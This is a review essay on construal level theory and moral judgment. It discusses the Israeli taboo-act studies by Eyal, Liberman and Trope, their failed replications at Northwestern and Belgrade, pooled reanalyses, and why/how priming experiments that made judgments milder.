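# Construal level theory and moral judgment: does distance make people and language models judge by principle?

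## What construal level theory says and what it predicts about moral judgment

Construal level theory, from social psychology, describes how people think about things they cannot experience directly, such as next year, another country, a stranger's life or an event that may never happen. Its main claim is that people think of distant things in abstract terms, by their purpose and essential features, and of near things in concrete terms, by their means, details and setting. Yaacov Trope of New York University and Nira Liberman of Tel Aviv University developed the theory. They set it out for future events in *Temporal Construal* (2003) and extended it in *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance* (2010), which treats time, space, social distance and hypotheticality as forms of psychological distance.

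Moral principles are abstract, and excuses are mostly details. The theory therefore predicts that people will rely more on principle when they judge an act from a distance, and give more weight to the particular circumstances when they judge the same act from close by. If so, a person could hold a stricter standard for next year than for tomorrow, and the answer a citizen, a judge or a language model gives to a moral question would depend partly on how the question is put.

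### The four distances and the two levels

Psychological distance is how far an event is from the self, here and now. It comes in four kinds: time (tomorrow or next year), space (this street or another continent), social relation (oneself, a friend, a stranger) and likelihood, which Trope and Liberman call hypotheticality. Distance is always measured from the person judging, so a wedding in Lima is far away for a guest in Oslo and near for a local caterer.

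Trope and Liberman think that people register all four kinds of distance as the same sort of thing. They cite an experiment by Bar-Anan and colleagues in which participants saw landscape photographs with an arrow pointing to a near or a far spot. Each arrow carried a word, such as "tomorrow" or "year", "we" or "others", "sure" or "maybe". Participants responded faster when the word matched the place, such as "others" on a far arrow, whether they had to judge the place or read the word.

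The four kinds of distance still differ in ways that matter for moral experiments. Social distance usually makes people less positive, as Trope and Liberman point out, while distance in time usually makes them more positive. People may therefore judge a stranger more harshly just because they feel cooler towards strangers, without thinking more abstractly. That explanation is less plausible if they judge an act more harshly when it is set next year.

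Construal level is how abstractly someone represents a thing in the mind. Thinking of a mobile phone as "a communication device" keeps its function but leaves out its size, and thinking of playing ball as "having fun" leaves out the ball. Abstraction also adds meaning, since "having fun" marks the activity as pleasant and connects it with parties, which "playing ball" does not. The same object can be abstracted in different ways depending on a person's goal. Someone trying to reach a friend may see the phone as a way to communicate, which a computer with an internet connection could replace, while a pickpocket may see it as something to steal, like a wallet.

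Trope and Liberman propose two tests for telling high-level features from low-level ones. The first is centrality, or how much the meaning of a thing changes when the feature changes. A guest lecture changes more with a new speaker than with a new room. The second is subordination, which means that the importance of a low-level feature depends on a high-level one. The location of the lecture matters only if the topic is interesting, but the topic matters even if the location is inconvenient. Moral principles seem to be higher-level than most excuses on both tests. Whether an act was theft affects its meaning more than the time of day does, and people look for an excuse only once they see something to excuse.

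### How researchers measure construal level

Much of the measurement in this field relies on the distinction between how and why a person does something. The distinction comes from action identification theory, which the psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner published in 1987. People can describe any action in many ways, some low-level (how it is done) and others high-level (why it is done). *Levels of Personal Agency* (Vallacher and Wegner, 1989) measured individual differences in the level people favour with a questionnaire, the Behavior Identification Form (BIF). UBC Sauder's reference page on the scale, *Behavior Identification Form (BIF)*, lists 25 items, each with a forced choice between a low-level and a high-level description. For "making a list", the choices are "writing things down" and "getting organized".

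Respondents get one point for each item where they choose the description that gives the action's purpose. For "locking a door", "securing the house" scores one point and "putting a key in the lock" scores none. Total scores on the 25 items range from 0 to 25.

Vallacher and Wegner used the form to compare people. Researchers on construal level also use it to compare situations. They ask one group to imagine the actions as near and another to imagine them as far, then check whether the second group chooses more descriptions of purpose. Familiarity also affects the score, because people tend to identify well-practised actions by their purpose and unfamiliar ones by their mechanics. A preference for "securing the house" also doesn't show that the same person would put a moral rule above an excuse.

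### Why distance should make thinking abstract

The theory links distance to abstraction because abstract features change less as distance grows, so they remain a usable guide. Someone who means to contact a friend next month will probably still have that goal when the time comes, but may not be able to do it by e-mail, because the connection could fail on the day. From a month away, it is more useful to think "get in touch" than "send an e-mail". Trope and Liberman extend the argument to the other distances. More people use communication devices than use mobile phones, so the broader category is better for thinking about strangers. To recognise a chair from across a room, a viewer has to ignore its shadow and apparent size and rely on its shape.

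This would explain why people think abstractly about things they know little about. Trope and Liberman also claim that people overgeneralise the habit, and think abstractly about distant events even when they know the details. For example, the theory predicts that students will neglect the quality of a lecture room until the lecture is close, even if they know months ahead which room it will be in and are sure that it will not change. *Temporal Construal* traces the habit to everyday experience, in which people tend to learn the details of future events late and can often put off thinking about them. The claim of overgeneralisation makes the theory testable, because an experimenter can give two groups identical information, change only the date, and expect different answers.

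Trope and Liberman use a study by Fujita and colleagues to answer the rival explanation that people simply put less effort into thinking about distant matters and fall back on slogans. Fujita and colleagues showed people strong or weak arguments from a wildlife organisation, some about the orcas of Puget Sound in general and others about a single orca named Simon. Distance in time made people's attitudes more sensitive to the quality of the general arguments and less sensitive to the quality of the arguments about Simon. Carelessness could explain the result for Simon, but it should also have made people less sensitive to the quality of the general arguments.

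The theory also predicts an effect in the opposite direction, from abstraction to distance. For example, "having fun" brings to mind more remote occasions than "playing basketball outside" does. Mårtensson's review of the moral studies, *Construal Level Theory and Moral Judgments*, describes the relation as bidirectional. Trope and Liberman still warn against treating distance and construal level as one variable. Distance concerns when, where, to whom and whether an event occurs, while construal level concerns what occurs.

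The direct effect is the effect of distance on construal level itself. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) tested this effect for all four distances in *Effects of psychological distance on mental abstraction*. A downstream effect is an effect of distance on a judgment or choice, and is supposed to work through construal level. Either effect could exist without the other. Distance might change people's judgments by making them less emotional, without changing construal level, or it might make people think more abstractly without changing their judgments.

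### From distance to verdict

Trope and Liberman's experiment with a radio shows what a downstream effect should look like. Participants imagined buying a radio, either the next day or a year later, to listen to morning programmes. For some, the sound was good and the built-in clock nearly useless; for others, the sound was poor and the clock useful. Delay raised satisfaction with the good-sounding radio and lowered it with the poor-sounding one, whereas general optimism about the future would have raised both. The opposite shifts suggest that participants gave more weight to the radio's main purpose, and less to the clock, when the purchase was a year away.

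In the moral prediction, a principle plays the role that the sound played in the earlier example, and the circumstances play the role of the clock. *Temporal Construal* gives an example. If people think worse of "cheating" than of "peeking at my neighbor's exam to compare answers", they should judge the act more harshly when it is in the distant future, because they are then more likely to think of it as cheating. Tal Eyal and Liberman make the general argument in a chapter, *Morality and psychological distance*. Values and moral rules tend to be abstract and general, they argue, so people are more likely to use them for distant events. Eyal, Liberman and Trope (2008) tested this prediction in *Judging near and distant virtue and vice*, using acts such as eating one's dead dog.

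Laid out as a chain, the prediction has three links. Distance raises construal level. A higher construal level raises the weight of principles over circumstances. The new weight changes the verdict. A simple formula makes the last two links concrete. It is an illustration only and does not come from the literature:

verdict = w × principle + (1 − w) × circumstances

Here w is the weight of the principle, between 0 and 1, and negative numbers stand for condemnation. Suppose an act scores −5 on the principle and +1 on mitigating circumstances, which are details that make the violation seem less serious. With w = 0.5, the verdict is −2. If distance raises w to 0.8, the verdict becomes −3.8, which is almost twice as severe even though the act and the facts are the same.

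| Case | Principle | Circumstances | Verdict at w = 0.5 | Verdict at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong act, mitigating details | −5 | +1 | −2.0 | −3.8 |
| Wrong act, details that do not mitigate | −5 | −5 | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| Wrong act, aggravating details | −5 | −8 | −6.5 | −5.6 |
| Good act, suspect motive | +5 | −1 | +2.0 | +3.8 |

The shift in the verdict equals the change in w multiplied by the gap between principle and circumstances. If the circumstances make an act look as bad as the principle does, the gap is zero and changing w does not affect the verdict. A study of wrongs without a real excuse therefore cannot test the prediction, however large its sample. If the circumstances make the act look worse than the principle does, distance should make judgment milder. So "distant wrongs look worse" is shorthand for a prediction that applies only to wrongs with an excuse. Similarly,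 a generous act with a questionable motive should look better from afar.

The formula assumes everyone knows which principle applies. Often several principles apply, just as a phone can be seen as a communication device or as a small object worth stealing, and the weight w does not determine which one to use.

### Three manipulations and three outcomes

Experimenters have tried to start this chain in three ways. Researchers often treat these as interchangeable, although they act at different points in the chain.

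In a distance manipulation, researchers describe the same event as near or far: tomorrow or next year, in this city or abroad, done by a friend or a stranger, likely or unlikely. Telling people that a case is hypothetical is also a distance manipulation. Of the three methods, only distance manipulations test the whole chain from distance to moral judgment.

A mindset manipulation puts people into an abstract or a concrete way of thinking before they judge, usually with an unrelated task. In the why/how task, they repeatedly answer either why they would do something or how. In a study of probability judgments, Wakslak and Trope instead had participants name either a broader category or a specific example for each of 40 objects. Such tasks skip the link from distance to construal level, so they can affect judgment when distance has no direct effect, or fail to affect it when distance does.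 Gong and Medin (2012), in *Construal levels and moral judgment*, primed construal level in four experiments and found more extreme moral judgments at the concrete level, contrary to what Eyal and colleagues had found with distance. Mårtensson finds that most of the studies in her review link abstract thinking to stronger moral judgments, but she also reports inconsistencies, which she attributes to limits of method and differences in theoretical standpoint.

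In a wording manipulation, researchers ask about an issue either as a general rule or as a specific case. Judges and legislators meet moral questions in these two forms, and so does a language model when one user asks for its view of lying and another asks what to tell a dying relative. But the two forms contain different information. The person in the example above has only the principle to go on when asked whether such acts are wrong in general, and answers −5. When the question describes the case and its excuse, the same person answers −2, although w is still 0.5. People can therefore show the abstract/concrete paradox, accepting a general statement but rejecting its application to a specific case (or the reverse), without any change in how abstractly they think.

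Researchers also differ in what they measure afterwards. Many ask participants to rate how wrong an act is. These severity ratings are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Participants may give a higher rating because they put more weight on the principle, because the principle itself now seems more serious to them, or because they are in a bad mood.

Some researchers instead test whether the principle or the circumstances count more. They may ask people to choose between a description based on the principle and one based on the circumstances, or they may vary the excuse and measure how much the verdict changes. In the formula, adding the mitigating detail (+1 in place of −5) softens the verdict by 3 points when w is 0.5 but by only 1.2 points when w is 0.8. This decrease in the excuse's effect is closer to the theory's main claim than the overall level of blame is.

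The remaining outcome is agreement between stated principle and verdict, which matters most to anyone who asks about a person's or a model's values in order to predict its decisions. Agreement can rise while average severity stays the same. Suppose one person condemns an act at −4 on principle, another approves of it at +4, and the circumstances count for 0 with both. If w, the weight on principle, rises from 0.5 to 0.8, their verdicts move from −2 and +2 to −3.2 and +3.2. Each verdict is now closer to that person's principles, but the average is still zero.

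### Effect sizes, intervals and replications

Studies use different rating scales, so researchers compare their results using a standardised effect size called d. It is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. If the "next year" group rates an act 1 point more wrong on average than the "tomorrow" group, and the standard deviation is 2 points, d is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Some researchers report g, which is d corrected for small samples.

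A confidence interval gives the range of effects with which the data are reasonably compatible. If researchers ran the same study many times, about 95 in 100 of their 95% intervals would contain the true effect. With 20 people in each group, an observed d of 0.5 has an interval from about −0.1 to 1.1, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a very large one. With 2,000 in each group, the interval narrows to 0.44 to 0.56.

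A direct replication repeats a study with materials and a procedure as close to the original as possible. If a much larger direct replication finds no effect, that counts against the original result. When a study with new scenarios and a different task finds no effect, defenders of the theory can blame the new materials, and it is often hard to prove them wrong.

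## Taboo acts imagined tomorrow or next year

Eyal, Liberman and Trope tested the moral prediction in *Judging near and distant virtue and vice* with short stories about taboo acts. Their participants in Israel judged the acts more harshly when they imagined them happening in a year rather than tomorrow. When other researchers later reused the stories, participants in Illinois judged the acts a year away more mildly, and in Belgrade the date made no clear difference. In two of the studies, people rated the acts as more wrong when they judged from another person's point of view than from their own.

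### The stories and their excuses

Three stories appear in most of these experiments. In the first, a woman clearing out her closet finds a worn-out Israeli flag, cuts it into small pieces and cleans her house with the rags. In the second, a brother and sister are alone at home and decide to make love just once. She is already taking birth control pills, and he uses a condom. They both enjoy it but decide not to do it again, and they promise to keep it secret. In the third, a car kills the neighbours' dog in front of their house, and a member of the family, who has heard that dog meat is delicious, suggests cooking it for dinner.

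Eyal and colleagues adapted the stories from work by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his co-authors on acts that disgust people but hurt nobody. Most of the details are meant to remove a reason to object. Contraception reduces the risk of pregnancy, secrecy protects the rest of the family, the dog was killed by a car rather than by the family, and the flag was already worn out. A reader who still condemns the act has to rely on a rule, such as the taboo on incest or respect for the flag.

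Distance is supposed to make readers give these details less weight, so the prediction holds only for readers who accept them as excuses. A reader who finds the siblings' precautions irrelevant should judge the siblings about the same whether the act is set tomorrow or next year. A reader who sees the siblings' enjoyment, or the family's curiosity about the taste of dog, as a further offence should judge the act less harshly when it is set next year.

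### The four Israeli studies

In Study 1, Eyal and colleagues asked people how they would describe such acts, before asking how wrong the acts are. Participants chose between a description in terms of a moral principle and one in terms of the concrete action. For the flag, the options were desecrating a national symbol and cutting a flag into rags, according to a later paper, *The effects of psychological distance on spontaneous justice inferences*. Participants chose the moral description more often for acts set in the distant future.

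This choice is the closest the four studies come to observing the middle step in the causal chain, but it is a doubtful measure of abstraction. "Desecrating a national symbol" is more abstract than "cutting a flag into rags", but it is also an accusation, so someone who disapproved more of the distant act for any reason would also be more likely to choose it. On the Behavior Identification Form, the high-level description of an action gives its purpose, and the woman's purpose is to clean her house. "Reusing old cloth" would be an abstract description that doesn't assign blame.

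In Study 2, 58 participants read the three stories and imagined the events happening either the next day or the next year. They rated each act from −5 (very wrong) to +5 (completely acceptable). Those who imagined the acts happening the next year judged them more harshly.

Study 3 replaced time with social distance. It kept the flag and dog stories and added four more, about a girl who pushes another child off a swing, cousins who kiss each other on the mouth, a man who breaks a promise to his dying parent, and a man who eats with his hands in public. Half of the 40 participants focused on their own thoughts and feelings. The other half thought of a specific person they knew and judged the acts from that person's viewpoint, and they rated the acts as more wrong than the first half did.

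In Study 4, 47 participants rated good acts, set the next day or a year later, on a scale from 1 (not at all virtuous) to 7 (extremely virtuous). The stories included details that made the acts less creditable. In one, a fashion company's donation to the poor improves its sales. Participants rated the acts as more virtuous when they were a year away. As in the radio experiment, distance shifted the ratings of good and bad acts in opposite directions. This counts against the explanation that people are generally gloomier or stricter about the future, which would have lowered both ratings.

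But these studies each divided only 40 to 58 people between two conditions, so the 95% interval around an observed d extends at least 0.5 in each direction. Each study could have found a large effect when the true one was slight.

### The replication at Northwestern University

Gong and Medin's experiments with mindset manipulations had produced results opposite to those predicted. To check whether their method was responsible, they repeated Study 2 with its original manipulation, using instructions that Tal Eyal supplied and helped to translate from Hebrew. An experimenter who did not know the hypothesis approached 36 students in the university's student centre and tested them one at a time. The students read the flag, dog and incest stories and imagined the events happening either tomorrow or a year from now.

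Gong and Medin state that the students judged the acts less harshly when the acts were a year away, the reverse of the Israeli result. Their printed averages contradict this. After reversing the scale so that higher numbers meant harsher judgments, they give 3.48 for the distant future and 2.04 for the near future, which would mean the students judged the distant acts more harshly. The most likely explanation is that the two numbers were swapped, since Gong and Medin treat the result as a reversal in the rest of the paper. The pooled data described below support this explanation.

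The 1.44-point difference is a large effect (d of about 0.8), but with about 18 people in each group, the confidence interval for d runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.5. This replication is smaller than the study it challenges, and on its own it is weak evidence that closeness makes people harsher.

### The Belgrade replications

In *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, Iris Žeželj and Biljana Jokić (2014) tried to resolve the conflict by repeating Studies 2, 3 and 4 of the Israeli series at Belgrade University, with materials from the original researchers. They preregistered their plan and chose sample sizes that would give a 95% chance of detecting effects as large as the original ones. Two bilingual translators translated the stories into Serbian, then back into English to check the translation. Psychology students filled in paper booklets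 in groups of up to ten, supervised by doctoral students who did not know the hypothesis.

Time had no detectable effect on how the students judged transgressions. On a scale from −5 to +5, the 116 students gave an average of −2.32 to acts set next year and −2.44 to acts set the next day. The effect size was g = −0.06 (interval −0.43 to 0.31), where a negative value means the difference runs against the theory. A medium-sized effect in the predicted direction is therefore unlikely in this population, but a small one is possible. Only the dog story came close to a reliable difference, with students judging the near event more harshly (−4.19) than the distant one (−3.44).

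Žeželj and Jokić also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses account for the data. They report 1.12 in favour of no effect, which would move someone who began with even odds to only about 53% confidence that time makes no difference. This figure is hard to reconcile with their other results. Their study of good acts found a larger difference among fewer people, which should be weaker evidence for no effect, yet its Bayes factor was 3.04 in favour of no effect. The same default method gives a factor of roughly 6 when applied to the test statistic they report for the transgressions. Relying on the interval instead of the Bayes factor avoids the problem.

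Among the 84 students who rated good acts, the difference again ran slightly against the theory, with average ratings of 4.55 for acts set a year away and 4.87 for acts set the next day (g = −0.26). If distance had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 23 times in 100. Žeželj and Jokić report a confidence interval of −0.52 to −0.002, which excludes zero and so conflicts with their significance test. The usual formula gives about −0.7 to 0.2 for a sample of this size.

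Social distance did have a clear effect. On a five-point scale of wrongness, the 105 students gave the six acts an average of 3.91 from the other person's viewpoint and 3.47 from their own. The effect size was g = 0.62, with an interval of about 0.2 to 1.0 by the usual formula. The printed interval, 0.48 to 0.75, is too narrow for 105 people. The Bayes factor favoured a real difference by about 14 to 1. For individual acts, the difference was statistically reliable for the dog and the broken promise, and weaker but in the same direction for the swing, the flag and the kiss.

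| Comparison | Israel | Northwestern | Belgrade | All data pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong acts: next year or tomorrow | Harsher for next year (58 people) | Milder for next year (36) | No clear difference, g = −0.06 (116) | g = −0.07 (210) |
| Wrong acts: another's viewpoint or one's own | Harsher from another's (40) | Not tested | Harsher from another's, g = 0.62 (105) | g = 0.62 (145) |
| Good acts: next year or tomorrow | More virtuous for next year (47) | Not tested | No clear difference, g = −0.26 (84) | g = 0.06 (131) |

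### What the pooled data can settle

The Israeli and American researchers gave Žeželj and Jokić their data, so all the participants could be analysed together. Across the 210 people who judged transgressions at the two dates, the effect of time was −0.07, with an interval from −0.32 to 0.19. Across the 131 people who judged good acts, it was 0.06.

These averages are close to zero partly because they combine results that point in different directions. Žeželj and Jokić found that the effect of time depended on the laboratory, both for transgressions (p = .018) and for good acts (p = .01). If time had the same effect everywhere, differences this large between laboratories would arise in about 2 in 100 samples for transgressions and 1 in 100 for good acts. They found no such dependence for social distance.

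The pooled averages also show that Gong and Medin's sentence is almost certainly right and that their two printed means were swapped. With the scale reversed so that higher is harsher, the average for all 210 people is 2.76 for next year and 2.89 for tomorrow, and the Serbian averages are 2.32 and 2.44. The Israeli averages can be estimated from these figures by assuming that each laboratory divided its participants about evenly between the dates. If the American students averaged 2.04 for next year and 3.48 for tomorrow, the Israeli participants must have averaged about 4.1 and 3.4, which matches the published Israeli finding. If the American means were correct as printed, the Israeli averages would have to be about 3.2 and 4.3, the opposite of what Eyal and colleagues reported.

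The results may depend on the laboratory because Israelis differ culturally from the other participants, or because of publication bias. Journals prefer striking results, so the first published study of an effect tends to overstate it, and replications then find a smaller one. Either explanation would produce the same statistical pattern. If we leave out the original study because of this possible bias and treat the two replications as estimates of a single effect, their weighted average is about −0.2, with an interval from roughly −0.55 to 0.1. On that estimate, any effect of time in the predicted direction is probably very small for these three stories.

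### Other studies of distant wrongs

Studies that used different stories have given the theory more support. In *Temporal Distance and Moral Concerns* (2009), Jens Agerström and Fredrik Björklund found that people judged others' questionable behaviour more harshly when it lay in the distant future. Participants also attributed the behaviour more often to the person's character and less often to the situation. This fits the theory, since people usually excuse behaviour by pointing to the situation. *The Influence of Temporal and Spatial Distance on Moral Judgment* reports that, in a student sample, women judged transgressions as more severe in the distant future but men did not. Žeželj and Jokić also recorded gender and found that it made no significant difference.

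Mårtensson's review lists 13 studies in which abstract thinking or distance went with stronger moral judgment or more moral behaviour, and only two with the opposite result. The evidence is less one-sided than this count, because Agerström is an author of six of the 13, and several of the others measured something other than how wrong people think an act is, such as willingness to donate blood. Contrary results may also have been harder to publish. Gong and Medin write that editors at first rejected their paper because it did not explain why its results disagreed with those of the Israeli studies. They add that if they had published first, the other side would have had to explain the disagreement.

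One of the two opposing studies, Lammers's *Abstraction increases hypocrisy* (2012), may partly support the prediction. It compared how people judge themselves with how they judge others. Gong and Medin cited it in 2012 as evidence that abstract thinking makes people milder towards others, and Mårtensson classifies it the same way. But Žeželj and Jokić say it found harsher judgment of others and milder judgment of oneself, and so do Gong and Medin in their 2014 commentary on the Belgrade replication. The later account fits the title, since hypocrites condemn in others what they excuse in themselves. If it is correct, the study supports the prediction for other people's acts and contradicts it for one's own.

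Average severity may also be the wrong thing to measure. In *Construal level and free will beliefs shape perceptions*, participants near to and far from an actor judged him equally harshly overall but gave different weight to his intentions. A similar shift could have gone unnoticed in Belgrade. Neither Žeželj and Jokić nor Gong and Medin tested the stories without the excuses, so they could not tell whether the excuses counted for less at a distance.

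### Culture and the persuasiveness of excuses

Gong and Medin suggested culture as one explanation for the conflict. Perhaps Israeli participants accepted the mitigating details, while American students dismissed them as poor excuses. Thinking about the details would then make the Israelis judge less harshly, but have no effect on the Americans or even annoy them. Gong and Medin also cited survey evidence that young Israelis, more than young Americans, regard control over one's emotions as an essential part of adulthood. The Israeli participants may have held back their disgust at acts that felt close, which would make those acts seem less bad.

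The ratings show that the stories meant different things in different places. Israeli participants gave the flag story −2.48 on average, Americans −0.83 and Serbians +0.59, which is on the acceptable side of the scale. Žeželj and Jokić had predicted this in their registered plan. Someone who sees nothing wrong with cutting up a flag has no principle for distance to strengthen, so the story could not test the theory on many of the Serbian students. Gong and Medin's American students may also have been judging the treatment of another country's flag, because the story printed in the appendix still describes an Israeli one.

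The other two stories had a different weakness in Belgrade. On a scale that ends at −5, the students rated the incest story −3.93 and the dog story −3.82 on average. Many of them must have given ratings at or near −5, which left little room for harsher ones.

But the explanation from poor excuses is hard to reconcile with the Belgrade results as a whole, as Žeželj and Jokić point out. If Serbian students had found the mitigating details unconvincing, social distance should not have made them harsher either, yet it did, by more than half a standard deviation. A cultural explanation has to account for why the excuses worked in one experiment and not in another with students from the same university. A direct test would ask participants how good they find each excuse, then check whether time matters only for those who accept it. Three small samples from three countries cannot isolate culture,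 and the research on distant wrongs in seven societies is better suited to that.

### The kind of value at stake

Eyal, Liberman and Trope offered another explanation in their comment on the replication (2014). Psychologists often distinguish values that protect individuals, such as avoiding harm and being fair, from values that hold a group together, such as purity, loyalty and respect for authority. The acts in the taboo stories mostly violate group values. Eyal and colleagues suggest that social distance may bring these values to mind more than distance in time does. That would explain why manipulating social distance worked in Belgrade and manipulating distance in time did not.

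They also doubt that every participant finds a single principle in these stories. One reader may see two principles in conflict, because the siblings violate purity but harm no one. Another may be unable to name any value. In both cases, more attention to values need not lead to a harsher judgment, so the effect of distance is hard to predict. The authors expect the original result to return if participants first register their overall negative reaction to the act.

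The suggestion about group values is reasonable, but it was made after the results were known and doesn't fully fit them. It does not explain why time had an effect in the first Israeli study, which used the same stories. The effect of social distance in Belgrade also extended beyond taboos about purity. One of the two clearest results concerned a broken promise to a dying parent, and the story of the child pushed off the swing plainly involves harm.

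The doubt about principles also weakens the original evidence. Eyal and colleagues chose stories in which, in their view, the act violates an abstract principle but concrete details excuse it. If some readers treat "nobody was harmed" as a principle rather than a circumstance, distance could strengthen their reasons for excusing the act as well as their reasons for condemning it.

### Whether next year felt distant

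A simpler possible reason for the missing effect of time is that participants thought no more abstractly about next year than about tomorrow. Gong and Medin note in their 2014 commentary that none of the studies of temporal distance they discuss checked whether the manipulation had produced more abstract thinking. Žeželj and Jokić call for such checks in future work. Study 1 of the Israeli series comes closest to including one, but its abstract answers were also the ones that condemned the act.

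The manipulation is slight. Participants read a few sentences about a flag or a dog and must remember that the event will happen next year, although nothing else in the story depends on the date. A year may also not seem distant to everyone. Mårtensson mentions a study by Choi and colleagues in which Korean participants seemed less sure than Americans whether a year from now is near or distant.

Without a check on whether the date changed how abstractly people thought about the acts, a null result could mean that abstract thinking does not make people stricter, or that the word "year" did not make them think abstractly. The Belgrade result therefore does not refute the theory, but the Israeli result also supports it less, because nobody knows whether a change in thinking made those participants harsher.

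### Judging as oneself or as someone else

That leaves social distance as the best-replicated result, but its manipulation changes more than distance. In the studies of time, every participant gives their own opinion about an act set at one of two dates. In the social study, half of the participants give their own opinion and the other half answer as someone they know, so they are in effect guessing what another person would think.

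People may believe that others are more easily shocked than they are. A psychology student who sees herself as open-minded might rate the dog story a 3 for herself and a 4 for her uncle because she thinks he is conventional. She need not picture the act more abstractly when she answers for him, and might even imagine him at the table. The rating for another person probably also depends on whether the student thinks of a grandmother or a flatmate. If students prefer to look tolerant when they answer for themselves, that could widen the gap between the two ratings.

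The manipulation also moves the person judging, while the acts stay where they were. The family next door eats the dog in both conditions, and the participant is never the one who did it. Researchers could instead change how close the participant is to the wrongdoer, and Tumasjan and colleagues did something similar. According to Mårtensson, their participants rated an unfamiliar leader as less ethical than a familiar one after a transgression. But people's coolness towards strangers could also explain that result, so this design replaces one rival explanation with another.

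A study by Agerström, Björklund and Carlsson (2013) gives better support to the theory's reading. Mårtensson reports that participants gave more weight to moral principles from a third-person perspective than from a first-person one, and that how abstractly they construed the acts accounted for part of the difference. The Israeli and Serbian studies of social distance lack such a measure of construal. However, the link between construal and judgment is still a correlation between two responses from the same people, and those who disapprove more of an act may describe it more abstractly as a result.

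Ratings of good acts would distinguish between two explanations: that social distance makes people rely on principle, or that people merely assume others are sterner critics. When answering for someone else, people should rate a donation that also raises a company's sales as more virtuous under the first explanation and less virtuous under the second. Both the Israeli and the Serbian researchers had suitable stories for this test, but they varied only the date of the act.

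## When asking "why" made judgments milder

The word "year" may not make anyone think abstractly, so some researchers leave out distance and use a task unrelated to morality to change people's thinking directly. If abstract thinking gives principles more weight, people should condemn the taboo acts more after an abstract task than after a concrete one. Students in Gong and Medin's experiments condemned them less, and so did students in Belgrade later. Eyal, Liberman and Trope accepted this result but attributed it to the abstract task, arguing that its question, "why", makes people look for excuses.

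### The why/how task

Gong and Medin gave each student a sheet with a column of boxes joined by arrows. On the "why" sheet, the bottom box contained the words "improve and maintain health", and the arrows pointed up. The student wrote a reason for doing this in the next box, then a reason for that reason, and so on up to four answers. A student might write "to have more energy", then "to do well in my studies", "to get a good job" and "to have a good life". The "how" sheet had the same words in the top box, and each answer was a way to do what was written in the box above. "Eat healthy food" might lead to "cook at home", then "buy vegetables", then "go to the market on Saturday".

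The method assumes that students who have just moved from means to purposes will keep thinking about purposes when they turn to something else. Gong and Medin told the students that the booklet contained two independent studies, so they would not connect the health task with the moral stories that followed.

### Four experiments at Northwestern

In Study 1, the students judged the flag, incest and dog stories and a fourth about a student who copies answers in an exam. He isn't caught, and both he and the student he copied from get good grades. On a scale from −5 to 5, reversed so that higher numbers mean harsher judgments, the average was 2.55 after "why" and 3.67 after "how". The effect is very large (d of about 1.1), but with only 34 students, the confidence interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 1.8.

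| Study | Students | Task | Acts | After the abstract task | After the concrete task | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | Why/how | Three taboo acts and cheating | 2.55 | 3.67 | .004 |
| 2 | 46 | Why/how | Two wrongs from student life | 4.17 | 4.52 | .029 |
| 3 | 32 | Why/how | Two good acts | 4.03 | 4.75 | .021 |
| 4 | 42 | Naming categories or examples | As in Study 1 | 2.64 | 3.45 | .026 |

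Higher numbers mean harsher judgments in Studies 1, 2 and 4, and more praise in Study 3.

For Study 2, Gong and Medin chose wrongs that students might encounter. In one story, a girl abandons a friend who is in great danger from alcohol poisoning. In the other, a student has sex with a man her friend hoped to date. Judgments were again milder after participants were asked "why".

This study also included a manipulation check, which the studies of temporal distance lacked. The students retold each story from memory, and two coders who did not know which task each student had done sorted the words in the retellings into four types. From most to least abstract, these were adjectives ("responsible"), verbs for states ("love"), verbs that interpret an action ("betray") and verbs that describe an action without interpreting it ("call"). On a scale from 1 to 4, where higher means more abstract,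 the retellings averaged 2.04 after "why" and 1.77 after "how" (p = .033).

The students who used more abstract language disapproved less, so this check, unlike the choice of descriptions in the first Israeli study, does not confound abstraction with disapproval.

In Study 3, students rated good acts as less moral after being asked "why". They gave less praise as well as less blame, which rules out the idea that asking "why" simply makes people kinder.

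In Study 4, Gong and Medin replaced the health task with one about dogs, birds and fish. Half of the students named increasingly broad categories by answering questions such as "What is a dog an example of?" The other half named increasingly specific examples. The students who named categories made milder judgments, even though the task included no "why" questions.

### Repeats in Belgrade and Israel

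Žeželj and Jokić repeated Study 1 with 48 students as part of their preregistered project, and judgments were again milder after "why". On the original scale, where lower numbers are harsher, the average was −0.83 after "why" and −1.72 after "how" (g = −0.68, opposite to the theory's prediction). The usual formula gives a confidence interval for g of about −1.3 to −0.1, which is wider than the one they report. Their Bayes factor favours a real difference by less than 3 to 1, which they call scarce evidence.

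The flag story accounted for nearly two thirds of the overall difference and was the only story with a reliable effect on its own. Its average was 3.50 after "why" and 1.25 after "how", so both groups found the act acceptable. That gap was 2.25 points, compared with an average of only about 0.4 points on the other three stories.

Tal Eyal had meanwhile repeated two of the Northwestern experiments in Hebrew. According to Gong and Medin, the repeat of Study 1 found an effect in the same direction as the original, but it was not statistically reliable. The repeat of Study 4 found little if any difference.

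Žeželj and Jokić combined the data on the health task from all three laboratories. Across 163 people, judgments were harsher after "how" (g = −0.34). The averages they report (−2.35 and −3.03, with standard deviations of about 1.5) imply a somewhat larger effect, about −0.46. If each laboratory divided its participants evenly between the tasks, the 81 Israeli participants must have averaged about 3.2 after "why" and 3.5 after "how" on the reversed scale. That gap is about a third as large as the one at Northwestern.

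The original series also seems to have succeeded more often than studies this small should. If the true effect is about 0.46, a study with 32 to 46 people should reach significance only about a quarter to a third of the time, and four such studies should all do so less than 1% of the time. Either the effect was larger among the Northwestern students, or some less successful attempts or analyses went unreported.

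Even so, the result held up in a preregistered replication, unlike many findings in this field. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference abstract, reports that 19 of 20 randomly selected studies failed to replicate in tests with 6,513 people in total.

### Whether "why" brings out excuses

In a 2014 comment, Eyal, Liberman and Trope suggested that asking "why" had the opposite effect from the one researchers intended. People who have been practising giving reasons may go on to ask why the brother and sister slept together. They are likely to answer that the siblings loved each other or had made sure they were alone, and few would answer that the siblings were sinful. Looking for an explanation therefore brings the mitigating circumstances to mind and makes the taboo less prominent.

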